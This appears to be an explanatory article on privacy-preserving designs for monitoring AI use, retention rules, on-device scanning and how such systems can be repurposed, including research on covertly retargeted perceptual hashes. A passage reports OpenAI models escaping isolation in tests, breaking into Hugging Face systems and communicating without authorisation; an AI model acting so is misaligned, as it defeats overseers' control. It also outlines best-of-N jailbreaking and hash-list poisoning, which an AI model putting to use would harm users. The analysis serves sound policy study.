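# Privacy-preserving designs for monitoring AI usage and their limits against repurposing

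## What monitoring of AI use collects and how it can be repurposed

Monitoring AI usage means recording, sorting and analysing what people ask an AI system and what the system answers. The companies that run these systems do it to catch misuse, such as fraud or hacking, and to learn what effects their products have. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish descriptions of their monitoring. These records are sensitive because people bring medical worries, legal trouble and confidential work to AI systems. Engineers have therefore developed privacy-preserving designs that delete text early, divide access among several people, release only statistics about groups, or run the analysis on hardware that hides the text from the company's own staff.

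Repurposing means using a monitoring system or its data for a purpose other than the one for which the operator (the organisation that runs the monitoring, usually the AI provider) built and justified it. For example, software that labels weapons requests can label political speech once somebody rewrites its rules, and a log kept for abuse investigations can be used in a lawsuit. A design can protect privacy well at launch and still do little to prevent repurposing.

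### One conversation, from prompt to statistic

A programmer might ask a chatbot for a script that finds open ports on a network, the points at which a computer accepts connections. Administrators and intruders both run such scans every day.

A provider that receives a prompt also holds a good deal of information about the sender. OpenAI's *Your data*, a documentation page for developers, distinguishes "customer content" from "system data", which covers account information, usage statistics and billing. Different rules apply to each, so a customer who pays to keep content in Europe has no assurance that system data will stay there.

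The text then goes through classifiers, which are models or rules that label a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation, for example as a weapons request. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists several, including "Constitutional Classifiers", which can block both questions and answers. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules. The newest version also probes the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Monitoring can also check images by hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file that cannot practically be turned back into the file. Anthropic uses hash-matching to find known child sexual abuse images, which it reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house.

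If a classifier labels a port-scanning request as attempted hacking, it produces a flag, which consists of that label and whatever text and account data the operator stores with it. The label may well be wrong. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), which introduced a tool that groups conversations by topic, reported that the company's classifiers occasionally mistook questions about security, networking or web scraping for hacking attempts. They also flagged job seekers who wanted advice on their own résumés, because résumés contain a lot of personal information.

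The conversation is now stored in a log, and often in more than one. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. The company keeps them for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if the company judges this reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Some product features also store a copy of the conversation in order to function, and that copy stays until the customer deletes it.

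Under the consumer terms in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a chat that the user deletes leaves the company's back-end systems within 30 days. But if automated systems have flagged the chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Anthropic applies the same periods to business products such as Claude for Work. At those maximums, our programmer's "hacking" score would remain for five years after the text was deleted, and nobody could check the label against the text during that time.

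People then review a small share of conversations. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can by default read retained conversations with its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after it is flagged, and a log that they cannot alter records every access. Anthropic's investigators also compare patterns of use across accounts with threat data from other sources. Review creates new records of judgements about users and of links between accounts that the users never declared.

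The next step is enforcement, which at Anthropic ranges from altering the request to warnings, strikes, suspension or a ban. Whether or not it was flagged, the conversation may also be included in aggregate analysis, which releases statements about groups of conversations, such as a percentage calculated from a million of them, and not about single ones.

### Why providers monitor

Some misuse can't be detected from any single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Each variation alone can pass for an oddly worded question. Anthropic gives espionage and data-extortion campaigns as further cases. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) adds the company's account of attackers who had stolen the credentials of legitimate business customers. These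 cases are an argument for keeping text, and most kinds of repurposing depend on kept text.

Providers also monitor use for reasons other than detecting misuse. US law requires them to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists monitoring after release among the sources for the company's risk assessments. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on AI and work, draws on millions of anonymised conversations.

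A newer reason for monitoring is to watch the model itself. In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI models escaped their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI responded in August by extending its monitoring of chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons about its task. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) likens this to "thinking aloud". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states a goal of covering all workloads in which the model has tools, such as a browser or a command line. The monitors examine reasoning, tool actions and sequences of activity for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage and similar behaviour.

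OpenAI's binding rule is narrower than its goal. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company now requires such monitoring for tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations with models at or above the capability of GPT-5.6 Sol. For its stronger Astra-class models, it requires monitoring for all tool-enabled inference, meaning whenever the model runs with tools. Read literally, this would include customers' sessions, though OpenAI lists the requirement among its rules for research workloads. Whether customers' sessions are covered matters for privacy because an agent's reasoning restates its task. In a customer's session that task is the customer's business, so monitoring the model would also create a record of the customer.

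### Four kinds of repurposing

An operator can repurpose monitoring by changing what a classifier labels. With Anthropic's rule-based classifiers, this may take little more than writing new rules, which are used to produce training examples for a classifier on a different subject. Monitoring targets do change in practice. Before the 2024 US general election, Anthropic used Clio to find clusters of conversations about US politics and voting, to guard against misuse. An operator with other motives could use the same clusters to study political opinion.

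An operator can also search stored data for something it had not thought to look for when it collected the data. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from the investigation. It then ran them on reasoning its models had produced in training months earlier, and found that unauthorised communication between agents had grown more serious over one training run. This was not strictly repurposing, because the data were model logs rather than user chats and the purpose was still safety. But an operator could search last month's chats for union organisers in the same way.

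A new recipient is a person or body outside the original arrangement who obtains the data, such as the police, a litigant with a court order, a public agency or a buyer. Anthropic accepts requests for account records from agencies that investigate harm to children if they have a subpoena, a warrant or other valid process. It also states, in its section on terrorism, that it will comply with valid legal requests for data.

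The last kind is a new consequence, where research output becomes grounds for action against people. Anthropic presented Clio as a privacy-preserving research tool comparable to Google Trends, and said in the same post that its Trust and Safety staff could trace a suspicious cluster to the individual accounts behind it. In September 2024 they removed a network of automated accounts that was producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation in it broke the rules. Anthropic did not let Clio's output trigger enforcement automatically at that time, and it disclosed both uses together, so enforcement was hardly a hidden purpose. The case still shows that a research result can lead back to a person. Anthropic acknowledged that someone could misuse a system like Clio for inappropriate monitoring.

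The original purpose of data collection is open to dispute because companies write their terms broadly. A superseded Anthropic privacy policy listed preventing abuse as one purpose of data use, alongside improving services, conducting research, and meeting "legal, governmental and institutional policy obligations". It also allowed the company to use flagged conversations to improve its detection of violations. Very little counts as repurposing under terms this broad. A better test is whether a reuse fits the justification the operator gave for collecting the data. A reuse can fail that test even if it is lawful and the contract permits it.

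### Who might reuse the system

Six parties come into question, and they start from very different positions.

- An outsider sees only published results and can use the service like any customer.
- An insider is an employee or contractor of the operator with some access to data or controls.
- Management can order insiders to act and can rewrite the policies that restrain them.
- A new owner acquires the company, and with it the logs and the power to change the terms.
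- A government with an order can compel the operator to hand over data, or perhaps to alter the system.
- A supplier provides the chips, the cloud servers or the software on which the monitoring runs. Under Anthropic's June 2026 retention rule, for example, the text of customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock stays with Amazon.

What each of them can do depends heavily on encryption, which scrambles data so that it can't be read without a key, a secret string of digits. Anyone who has a copy of the key can read everything encrypted under it.

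### A test in four questions

Large banks had to work out something similar before they could use the strongest models. Eight members of an association of systemically important US firms spent months on it with Anthropic, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* relates. They wanted to know who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when a human may look. Those questions describe a system at rest. To judge repurposing one has to ask about change:

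1. What act would the reuse require?
2. Who can do it alone?
3. Who would see it?
4. Does it reach data already collected?

Suppose someone at an AI provider wants to know which users are planning a strike. The provider stores readable text for 30 days, holds its own encryption keys and publishes nothing about changes to its classifiers.

| Reuse | Act required | Who can do it alone | Who would see it | Reaches old data? |
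|---|---|---|---|---|
| New target: the live classifier also labels talk of strikes | New rules, and a release of the changed classifier | Staff who control releases | Colleagues who review changes | No |
| New question: a search of the log for strikes | One query | Any insider with read access | Whoever checks the access records, if anyone does | Yes, 30 days back |
| New recipient: an agency obtains the matching accounts | A legal order and an export | Nobody: the agency needs the operator to comply | The operator's lawyers, and the users if someone tells them | Yes |
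| New consequence: a research cluster on strikes leads to bans | A decision to trace the cluster to its accounts | Management | The banned users, who may never learn the reason | Yes, while the link to accounts exists |

Searching the log takes the least effort of these and leaves the least trace. It is also the one a shorter retention period affects most directly, whereas giving the monitoring a new target would work just as well at a provider that kept nothing.

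The answers determine whether a safeguard prevents reuse, makes it visible, shifts trust or does none of these. A safeguard prevents reuse if the party cannot carry it out even after a change of mind. It makes reuse visible if the party can still carry it out but cannot avoid leaving evidence that someone outside its control can check. It shifts trust if the party can no longer act alone but someone else now can, typically whoever holds the keys, writes the rules or ships the software. If a safeguard does none of these, the party must be trusted as much as before.

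Whether a monitoring design prevents repurposing depends on who would reuse the data and why. Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keep monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, where the customer can choose to use its own encryption keys, and Willing notes that the customer decides who reviews flagged activity. If only the customer holds the keys, this can prevent an Anthropic employee from reading stored text out of curiosity. But people who use Claude at work must then trust their employer, who may be the party they least want reading the log.

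### Technical and procedural safeguards

A technical safeguard is a limit enforced by mathematics, hardware or missing data, and it holds even if the operator changes its mind. Procedural safeguards rely on policy, contracts, law or staff discipline, and work only as long as people follow them. Only technical safeguards can prevent reuse in the sense above, though a procedural one with a vigilant outside auditor can make reuse visible.

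Providers can change procedural limits quickly. Zero data retention is a contract term under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and answers after responding, with stated exceptions. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew it for its most capable models and required 30 days of storage. Less than three months later, after complaints from business customers, the company offered it again to eligible ones as a stopgap. Customers' bargaining power played a large part in these changes. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company may modify or withdraw the new offer as well. OpenAI likewise reserves the right to end zero retention on particular models for particular customers, with written notice, where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read what the classifiers flag.

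Many safeguards are partly technical and partly procedural. Deleted text cannot be recovered, provided no copy survives, but the commitment to delete next month's text is a policy. A log that reviewers cannot alter is a technical limit on the reviewers, but customers who cannot inspect it must trust the operator that it exists. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) previews Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems examine related requests together and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Where OpenAI stores the text, the customer holds the keys and OpenAI's staff have no copy of them. If the system works as described, staff are technically unable to read the stored text, but this does not fix which categories the automated review searches for.

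## Running the classifier on the device or without keeping the text

Two monitoring designs avoid storing users' text centrally, so the operator cannot search it later. In the first, the classifier runs on the user's own phone or computer and produces only a warning, a block or a count. In the second, it runs on the operator's server, scores the text as it passes through, and keeps only the score or nothing. Both designs remove the central archive that made it possible to search old conversations with one query in the strike example, but whoever ships the classifier still decides what it looks for.

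### A classifier on the phone

Google ships a current example with Android. Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* describes SafetyCore as a system service, for Android 9 and later, that gives apps common tools to protect users from unwanted content. Google Messages uses it for Sensitive Content Warnings, which detect nude images:

1. Messages hands SafetyCore an image and requests a classification.
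2. A model stored on the phone estimates whether the image contains nudity.
3. The result goes back to Messages, which blurs an incoming image or interrupts the sending of an outgoing one with a warning.
4. The user decides whether to go ahead anyway.

According to Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users*, the company's servers receive no identifiable data, classified content or results. Android Authority's *Google Messages is rolling out its new warning for explicit images* (2025) reported that the warnings are on by default for teenagers and supervised users, while adults have to switch them on. Android Authority notes elsewhere that SafetyCore classifies content only when an app requests it. A new model would therefore search the photos already on a phone only if somebody also changed an app, or Android itself, to send them to it.

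Android also has an interface, documented in Android Developers' *ContentSafetyManager*, that lets approved apps check a file and show the user a notice about restricted content. An app that withheld the file because of the check's result would turn the warning into a block.

A count does require data to leave the phone. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, explain how Google will measure how well SafetyCore's classifiers perform. Phones send encrypted reports that Google's servers can decrypt only as a noisy total over many phones. Engineers can then adjust the classifiers' thresholds and ship updates without seeing anybody's images. The total protects individual users, but if Google retrained the classifier to recognise a protest symbol, the same reports would measure how widely people share that symbol.

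The maintainers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, have said that SafetyCore does not provide client-side scanning (The Hacker News, 2025). In client-side scanning, software on the device examines content before encryption and alerts someone other than the user when it finds targeted material. By Google's description, the maintainers are right, because only the user gets the result. But an update can change who gets it. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021) describes a nudity detector for children's phones that Apple announced in 2021. It would have warned users under eighteen and, for those under thirteen, also informed their parents. The same kind of model that protects a teenager from unwanted pictures can therefore also reveal to parents that their child is gay.

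Google publishes transparency logs for the SafetyCore package and says they verify its claims about the software. Such logs can help show that a phone runs the released version, but not what the model inside that version responds to.

### A classifier that scores text in passing

A chatbot that runs on a company's servers gains less from on-device classification. The prompt has to reach those servers anyway before the model can answer it, and a user could bypass the check by sending prompts from other software. Providers therefore usually put the classifier next to the model. If the operator also wants to keep no text, the process looks like this:

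1. The server decrypts the incoming prompt.
2. An input classifier gives it a score for each category, such as weapons or hacking.
3. If a score exceeds its threshold, the server refuses the request or passes it to a stricter check. Otherwise the model starts to answer.
4. An output classifier scores the answer as it grows and can stop it midway.
5. The server discards the text and keeps the scores, or nothing.

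Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers perform the middle three steps. The final step is a separate decision, because a provider can block in real time and still store every conversation for 30 days. Real-time classification alone is therefore no evidence that the provider discards anything.

The activation probes in the newest version are small classifiers in their own right. In its simplest form a probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

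score = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant and σ the squeezing function. Developers find *w* and *b* by fitting them to examples with known labels. A simple probe adds very little computation because the large model already does most of it. This makes probes attractive for safety but also easy to repurpose. A probe to detect talk of strikes would need labelled examples and one new list of weights, perhaps a few thousand numbers long. An operator could run it alongside the existing probes without storing any conversation text.

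The scores themselves can be sensitive. An employer could learn most of what it wanted to know from a table of account numbers, dates and values for "strike". As with the programmer's "hacking" score, nobody could check a value against the text.

Discarding text also makes safety monitoring less effective. Abelson and colleagues list the ability to group similar content across many accounts as an advantage of server-side scanning. An operator that keeps nothing cannot do this, or notice an attacker who tries hundreds of variations of one prompt. A running tally of scores for each account would restore part of this ability, so operators have a reason to keep scores even when they have promised to discard text.

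Suppose again that someone wants to find users who are planning a strike. The four questions give different answers for the two designs:

| Question | Classifier on the phone | Server classifier that keeps no text |
|---|---|---|
| What act would the reuse require? | An update with a new model, plus a change that sends the results out | A new classifier or probe, plus somewhere to store its scores |
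| Who can do it alone? | Whoever ships the software | Staff who control releases |
| Who would see it? | Researchers who take the update apart | Colleagues who review changes |
| Does it reach old data? | Yes, if the software can open what the phone still holds | No |

The server design protects old data better than the on-device design. A phone may hold years of photos, notes and messages, and Abelson and colleagues argue that only a minimal change would make a scanner report any of it, whether or not the owner meant to share it. Removing the central archive does not help much if one update can search the data stored on a billion phones.

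Outsiders can inspect a classifier more easily when it runs on a phone than when it runs on a server. In 2021 they needed barely two weeks to reverse-engineer an image-matching algorithm found in iPhone software. They can examine a server classifier only by sending it prompts and looking at the answers, which would be the same whether the server discarded each prompt or wrote a copy to disk. If a planted prompt later appeared in a leak or a court file, that would prove the operator had kept it, but its absence would not prove that the operator had discarded it. Outsiders therefore have to take the operator's word that the server keeps no prompts, even when that is true.

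### Apple's plan to match photos on the phone

In August 2021 Apple announced a more ambitious on-device design than SafetyCore. It would check photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Most companies scanned for this material on their servers, where their machines could read every picture. Apple wanted to find the illegal pictures without learning anything about the others.

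The system relied on perceptual hashing, which gives similar pictures similar hashes. A resized or recompressed copy therefore still matches, whereas an ordinary file hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. A scanner flags a picture whenever its hash is within a set distance of a hash on the match list. With Apple's function, NeuralHash, only identical hashes counted as a match.

Apple could not simply publish the list. Offenders would use it to test their pictures, and some perceptual hashes leak more than their designers intended. Abelson and colleagues cite work by Neal Krawetz, who found that hashes from Microsoft's PhotoDNA can be turned back into tiny grey thumbnails, sometimes good enough to identify a person. Apple's design dealt with this as follows:

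1. A hash entered the list only if child-safety organisations in two separate jurisdictions had supplied it.
2. Apple disguised the list cryptographically and installed it on every phone.
3. When a photo was about to go to iCloud, the phone computed its NeuralHash and attached a "safety voucher". The voucher held the result of the comparison in encrypted form, together with a low-resolution copy of the picture.
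4. Apple's servers could open the vouchers of matching photos only after an account had reached a threshold, which Apple set at thirty matches.
5. A second, secret hash function on Apple's servers then checked the opened pictures, and an Apple employee reviewed them before any report.

The comparison used private set intersection, a technique that finds the overlap between two sets without revealing the rest of either. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* adds that the phone also would not learn the result. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains that Apple's planned version reveals the overlap only if it is large enough.

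Threshold secret sharing enforced the 30-match minimum. In the standard form of this technique, the phone hides a key in a polynomial of degree 29 and places one point from it in each voucher. Thirty points determine the polynomial and reveal the key, just as two points determine a straight line. With only 29 points, every possible key remains equally likely. Since the servers could extract points only from the vouchers of matching photos, even Apple could not decrypt the vouchers from an account with 29 matches.

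Apple put the chance of a false positive at one in a trillion, according to Asecuritysite's *Apple’s CSAM System … Walking A Fine Balance?* (2021), but that figure covers only accidental matches. Within 48 hours of the NeuralHash code being published, anonymous programmers had deliberately made harmless pictures with the same hashes as other images. An attacker might send such pictures to a victim. Apple's answer was the second hash. Educated Guesswork, the blog of Mozilla's Eric Rescorla, quotes the company as saying that it chose this check to reject pictures altered to cause false matches.

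### Could the scope stay narrow?

The objection in *Bugs in our Pockets* is mostly about scope. The paper has fourteen authors, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, whose work underlies modern encryption. It credits Apple for publishing its design and for the talent behind it, but concludes that nobody could deploy such a system safely.

Abelson and colleagues argue that only a policy decision keeps other pictures off the match list, and only the lack of a software update keeps the scanner from covering text, voice or video. Apple could also lower the threshold of thirty or lift the restriction to photos on their way to iCloud. Governments can demand such changes, and they state that the European Union, Australia and the United Kingdom already had laws for making companies retarget existing scanning. Possessing the pictures behind the match list is a crime in many countries, so the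 list has to stay secret, and users could not tell if the scanning had been retargeted.

The authors cited precedents for this. From 2009 China required all new PCs to carry Green Dam, a program that its makers presented as a pornography filter. It also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. French and Dutch police took over the update server of EncroChat, a messaging service popular with drug dealers, and sent every phone a doctored version of the app. Apple had moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres under a state-owned company's control, and had removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian store. The authors also questioned the rule of two jurisdictions, asking what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same list.

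Defenders answered by pointing to the cryptography. Pinkas, in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, a review that Apple published, wrote that below the threshold everything stays encrypted, even if some of the photos are CSAM, and that the system can reveal nothing about other content. Bellare, in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, likewise wrote that a photo outside the database remains invisible to the system. This is much more private than having a server read every picture, and few people questioned the proofs behind it.

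The proofs, however, cover photos that do not match the list. Pinkas's statement about other content holds only if the list contains nothing but CSAM, which the cryptography did not establish. Apple relied on the child-safety organisations and an outside auditor it had not yet named to ensure that. The design prevented Apple from browsing its customers' photos, but customers had to trust whoever controlled the list.

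An on-device scanner makes government demands harder to refuse, because a company can more easily resist an order to build a surveillance system than an order to add entries to one that already runs on a billion devices. A defender could fairly reply that the scanner adds little risk from Apple itself. Apple can already install whatever it likes through an ordinary update, so a user who distrusts the company gains little by refusing one feature.

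Apple postponed the launch within about a month and later dropped the plan, according to dated notes in the blog post *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection*. *Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the critics' report, says more cautiously that Apple appears to have withdrawn the most ambitious parts. No government therefore ever tested Apple's resolve over this list, and the critics' forecast about it remains unconfirmed.

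### Hiding a second purpose

Abelson and colleagues also expected pressure to add face recognition, since the US clearing house for abuse reports looks for missing children as well. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* that the supplier of a hash function could secretly build in face recognition.

Their attacker might be an agency acting under a law that mandates scanning. It supplies the hash function, can add a few illegal-looking pictures to the list, and gets to see the pictures that the system flags. The researchers first trained ordinary models, which learned to give edited copies of a picture similar hashes and different pictures distant ones. They then trained ten dual-purpose models, each with a different target person. These models also saw 100 photos of the target, all under one label, and so learned to give that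 person's photos similar hashes. Every photo of anybody else had its own label, even where two photos showed the same person, which kept the models from becoming general face recognisers. Training minimised a weighted sum of the errors on both tasks:

L = (1 − w) · L_copy + w · L_face

The median results were as follows:

| Measure | Ordinary models | Dual-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of copy detection (average precision, out of 100) | 59.4 | 59.2 |
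| New photos of the target that matched | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| New photos of other people that matched earlier photos of them | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| False alarms per million ordinary pictures, whole system | 2,873 | 2,774 |

An inspector who measured copy detection or counted false alarms would find nothing unusual. Recall for face recognition varied considerably between targets, and about half of the photos that the models matched to a target showed somebody else. But an agency that receives the flagged photos can sort them with ordinary face recognition software.

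Adding 100 photos of a dissident to a list of abuse images would reveal the scheme. The researchers found that a single hash, the average of the target's hashes, worked almost as well. They then used dog photos as stand-ins for illegal pictures and made small changes to them until they had that hash. The altered photos looked nearly identical to the originals, so a curator shown an illegal picture altered this way would see only an illegal picture.

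The false-alarm rate in this experiment is much too high for real use. By the paper's figure, encrypted services carry about 4.5 billion images a day, so this rate would produce about 12 million false alarms daily. A real operator would choose a stricter threshold, but that would not remove the hidden function. At the strictest setting Jain and colleagues tested, the models still caught 65.5% of the target's photos.

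Apple's extra safeguards would probably have weakened this attack. The second hash function would not have confused a face with a doctored picture, and a human reviewer would have seen an innocent photo. But those protections depend on the company that runs the servers, and Jain and colleagues assume that the flagged pictures go directly to the attacker. An auditor with photos of the target would find the hidden function quickly, but would have to know whose photos to try.

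In *Experimental Analyses of the Physical Surveillance Risks in Client-Side Content Scanning*, Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that changes the list of hashes but not the hash function. A government that wants to watch a place, perhaps one where a journalist meets sources, adds hashes that match photos of it. When anyone takes a picture there, their phone then passes it on. This makes the users an "intermittent crowd-sourced camera", in the paper's phrase.

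To choose the hashes, the researchers collected photos of real locations from Instagram and took others themselves. They modelled the hashes of each scene as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and calculated which entries would cover them best. As in the other experiment, an attacker can alter illegal pictures to carry those hashes. The researchers used PDQ, a hash function already in use on servers, and a learned hash function. When the attacker controlled 0.2% of the list, they achieved surveillance rates above 30% without significantly changing the number of false positives. An earlier account, *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (Hooda, 2022), reported rates above 40% with 5% of the list.

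Jain and colleagues report that the US clearing house holds more than five million hashes. If the 0.2% share carries over to a list of that size, the attacker would have to plant about 10,000 hashes, which would be much harder if two independent organisations had to supply each one. But Hooda and colleagues argue that a poisoned list is harder to discover than a tampered hash function. Researchers can reverse-engineer the function on their own phones, and the next update may erase the hidden feature, while the list is secret and its curators rarely remove anything.

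They also found a conflict between accuracy and safety from misuse. A hash function that still recognises a picture after heavy editing has to treat a wider range of pictures as matches. In most settings, this made it easier to catch illegal copies but also to watch places.

### Letting the public verify the list

Even if the list has to stay secret, outsiders might be able to check some facts about it. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents three cryptographic protocols for this. The first lets anyone verify that outside groups have certified the list the system uses. The second lets the operator prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list, without disclosing what is. The third ensures that users eventually learn of false matches on their photos.

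These protocols would make some kinds of repurposing visible. If an operator secretly added the photo of the lone man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square to the list, it could no longer prove to a newspaper that asked that the photo wasn't there. The certifying groups would have to approve any new entry, so a government would need their cooperation as well as the operator's.

These safeguards would do less against the two hidden-purpose attacks. The doctored pictures look illegal, so honest certifiers would approve them. A proof of absence would help only if somebody requested it for a photo of the right person or place, and if it covered near matches as well as identical hashes. Notification looks more useful, because the targets would learn, though only afterwards, that someone had wrongly opened their pictures.

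Verification of this kind suits lists because a list has a fixed number of entries, and a given picture either matches one of them or doesn't. A learned classifier instead gives a score to every possible conversation, based on millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read like a list. An operator could publish a cryptographic commitment to those numbers, which fixes them without revealing them, and could in principle prove that a given text received a given score. But a trade union would want to know that the classifier ignores talk of strikes in any wording and any language, and no one can write out all those sentences to test them.

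Testers can try a large sample of inputs, which would expose a crude change of target but would not reliably expose a careful one. The models that Jain and colleagues trained behaved normally on thousands of faces and abnormally on one. AI providers match images against fixed lists, as Anthropic does for known abuse material, and the public protocols could apply there, but providers depend on learned classifiers for conversations.

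## Short retention periods and deletion

An operator that needs to store text to catch attacks spread over many requests can still limit the risk by deleting the text after a fixed period, often 30 days. A thief or a court can then obtain only the text that has not yet been deleted.

### How deletion works

The simplest method is an expiry date. The system timestamps each record on arrival, and an hourly or daily program removes those older than the limit. Deletion by the user is slower than it appears. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account at once, but OpenAI schedules its permanent deletion within 30 days.

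Deletion is harder when data is stored in more than one place. ChatGPT can save an uploaded file separately from the chat, and deleting the chat then leaves the file in place. Backups, which are snapshots of a whole storage system that engineers keep to restore it after a failure, also delay deletion. Removing one conversation from a finished snapshot is slow and risky, so operators usually wait for the whole snapshot to expire. OpenAI's backups may hold a deleted library file from a business workspace for up to 30 additional days. An operator that restores an old backup also has to repeat every deletion made since it was created, or the deleted chats will come back.

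Destroying the encryption key avoids the hunt for copies:

1. The system creates a random key for each conversation and encrypts the text with it.
2. It stores the key apart from the text, so that backups of the text contain only the encrypted version.
3. When the conversation expires, the system erases the key.
4. Every remaining copy of the encrypted text is now unreadable, wherever it is.

A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so nobody will recover it by guessing. At 32 bytes each, the keys to 300 million conversations take up less than 10 gigabytes, which makes them quick to erase but also easy to copy onto a memory stick and take away. Erasing a key doesn't make a conversation unreadable if a copy of the key survives, for example in a backup of the key store. It also has no effect on text that another system has already decrypted and saved. An operator that uses one key for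 a whole day's traffic can't erase it to delete one user's chat without losing everyone else's from that day.

Customers have to trust the operator's claim that no copy of the text or the key exists, just as they do when an operator says its server discards prompts.

### Looking back and looking forward

An operator that handles 10 million conversations a day and keeps each for 30 days stores 300 million at any time. If management decided to search for talk of a strike, it could search only those 300 million, or 70 million with a seven-day limit. Deletion is a technical safeguard for older conversations because they are no longer there to search.

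Deletion of future text is only a policy, and whoever controls the schedule can stop it. With a 30-day retention period, the archive covers 30 + *D* days of text once deletion has been off for *D* days. Stopping deletion requires no new classifier and makes no change visible to users, though engineers might notice the growing storage bill.

A short retention period therefore helps most when the operator does not expect the reuse, as with a theft or a legal order. It helps much less when the operator plans the reuse itself, because it can start saving the data.

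### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

Anthropic's and OpenAI's retention terms in late 2026 look similar for ordinary chats but differ widely for flagged ones. The table combines Anthropic's consumer terms with its business terms, which are given in *How long do you store my organization's data?*. It also combines OpenAI's ChatGPT terms with its terms for the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to access its models.

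| Data | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them; temporary chats up to 30 days |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, unless already de-identified and detached from the account |
| Chats used for training | Up to 5 years, de-identified | No separate period in these terms |
| Text of flagged chats | Up to 2 years | No fixed maximum; security or legal needs can extend the usual period |
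| Classifier scores | Up to 7 years for flagged chats | Up to 30 days in API logs, with exceptions for law and protection from harm |
| API traffic | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; some features keep a copy until the customer deletes it |
| Zero data retention | By agreement, restricted for the strongest models | By approval, with exceptions |

Anthropic's long periods at least have an end. A reader of OpenAI's terms can't work out when a flagged chat must go.

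The five-year period for training dates from August 2025. According to the blog Char, Anthropic gave consumer users until 28 September of that year to opt out of having their conversations used to train models. For users who opted out, the old 30-day rule for deleted chats continued. The longer period applies to new chats and to old ones that the user resumes. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but does not remove its text from models Anthropic has already trained on it.

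De-identification makes it harder to trace a five-year-old chat to its author, but anyone with access can still search the text. People often describe their employer, town or illness in enough detail to identify themselves.

Some changes have reduced retention. Under its 2024 terms, Anthropic kept feedback for ten years, and it now keeps it for five. It also kept classification scores for seven years for all products, whether or not a chat had been flagged. Flagging is now a condition of this retention.

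### The store of flagged material

Flagged chats can be kept past the 30-day limit, so even a low error rate builds up a large store of wrongly flagged ones. Suppose the classifier at the operator with 10 million daily conversations wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or 10,000 a day. If the operator keeps flagged text for two years, the maximum under Anthropic's terms, it will accumulate 7.3 million harmless conversations with labels such as "hacking". If it keeps the scores for seven years, it will have about 25.5 million wrong scores, and the text for about 18 million of them will have been deleted.

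Because real misuse is rare, mistakes make up a larger share of flagged conversations. If 100 conversations a day are genuine attacks and the classifier catches every one, 99% of the stored flagged conversations are still mistakes. Human reviewers can clear some of them. But Anthropic ties its published retention periods to the automated flag, and does not promise on its retention pages to delete a chat sooner if a reviewer clears it.

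Shortening ordinary retention from 30 days to seven would not shrink the two-year store of flagged conversations. An operator that keeps flagged conversations longer can also extend retention for any topic by writing a new classifier. If the operator starts flagging talk of strikes, those conversations move from the 30-day log to the two-year store, while the published retention terms stay the same.

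Other by-products can also outlast the text. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and similar texts have similar embeddings. An analyst who no longer has the conversations can compute the embedding of "organising a strike" and search for similar stored embeddings. A one-sentence summary, such as "the user asked how to organise warehouse workers", is even more convenient for the analyst.

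Retention terms often treat such by-products separately. Anthropic may keep anonymised or de-identified data for research and statistics beyond its normal retention periods, with no stated maximum. In OpenAI's API, a vector store, which holds embeddings of a customer's files, stays until the customer deletes it. To make deletion complete, a builder would have to give every score, embedding and summary the same expiry date as the conversation it came from, or encrypt them all with that conversation's key so that erasing the key makes them unreadable along with the text.

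### Zero retention for the strongest models

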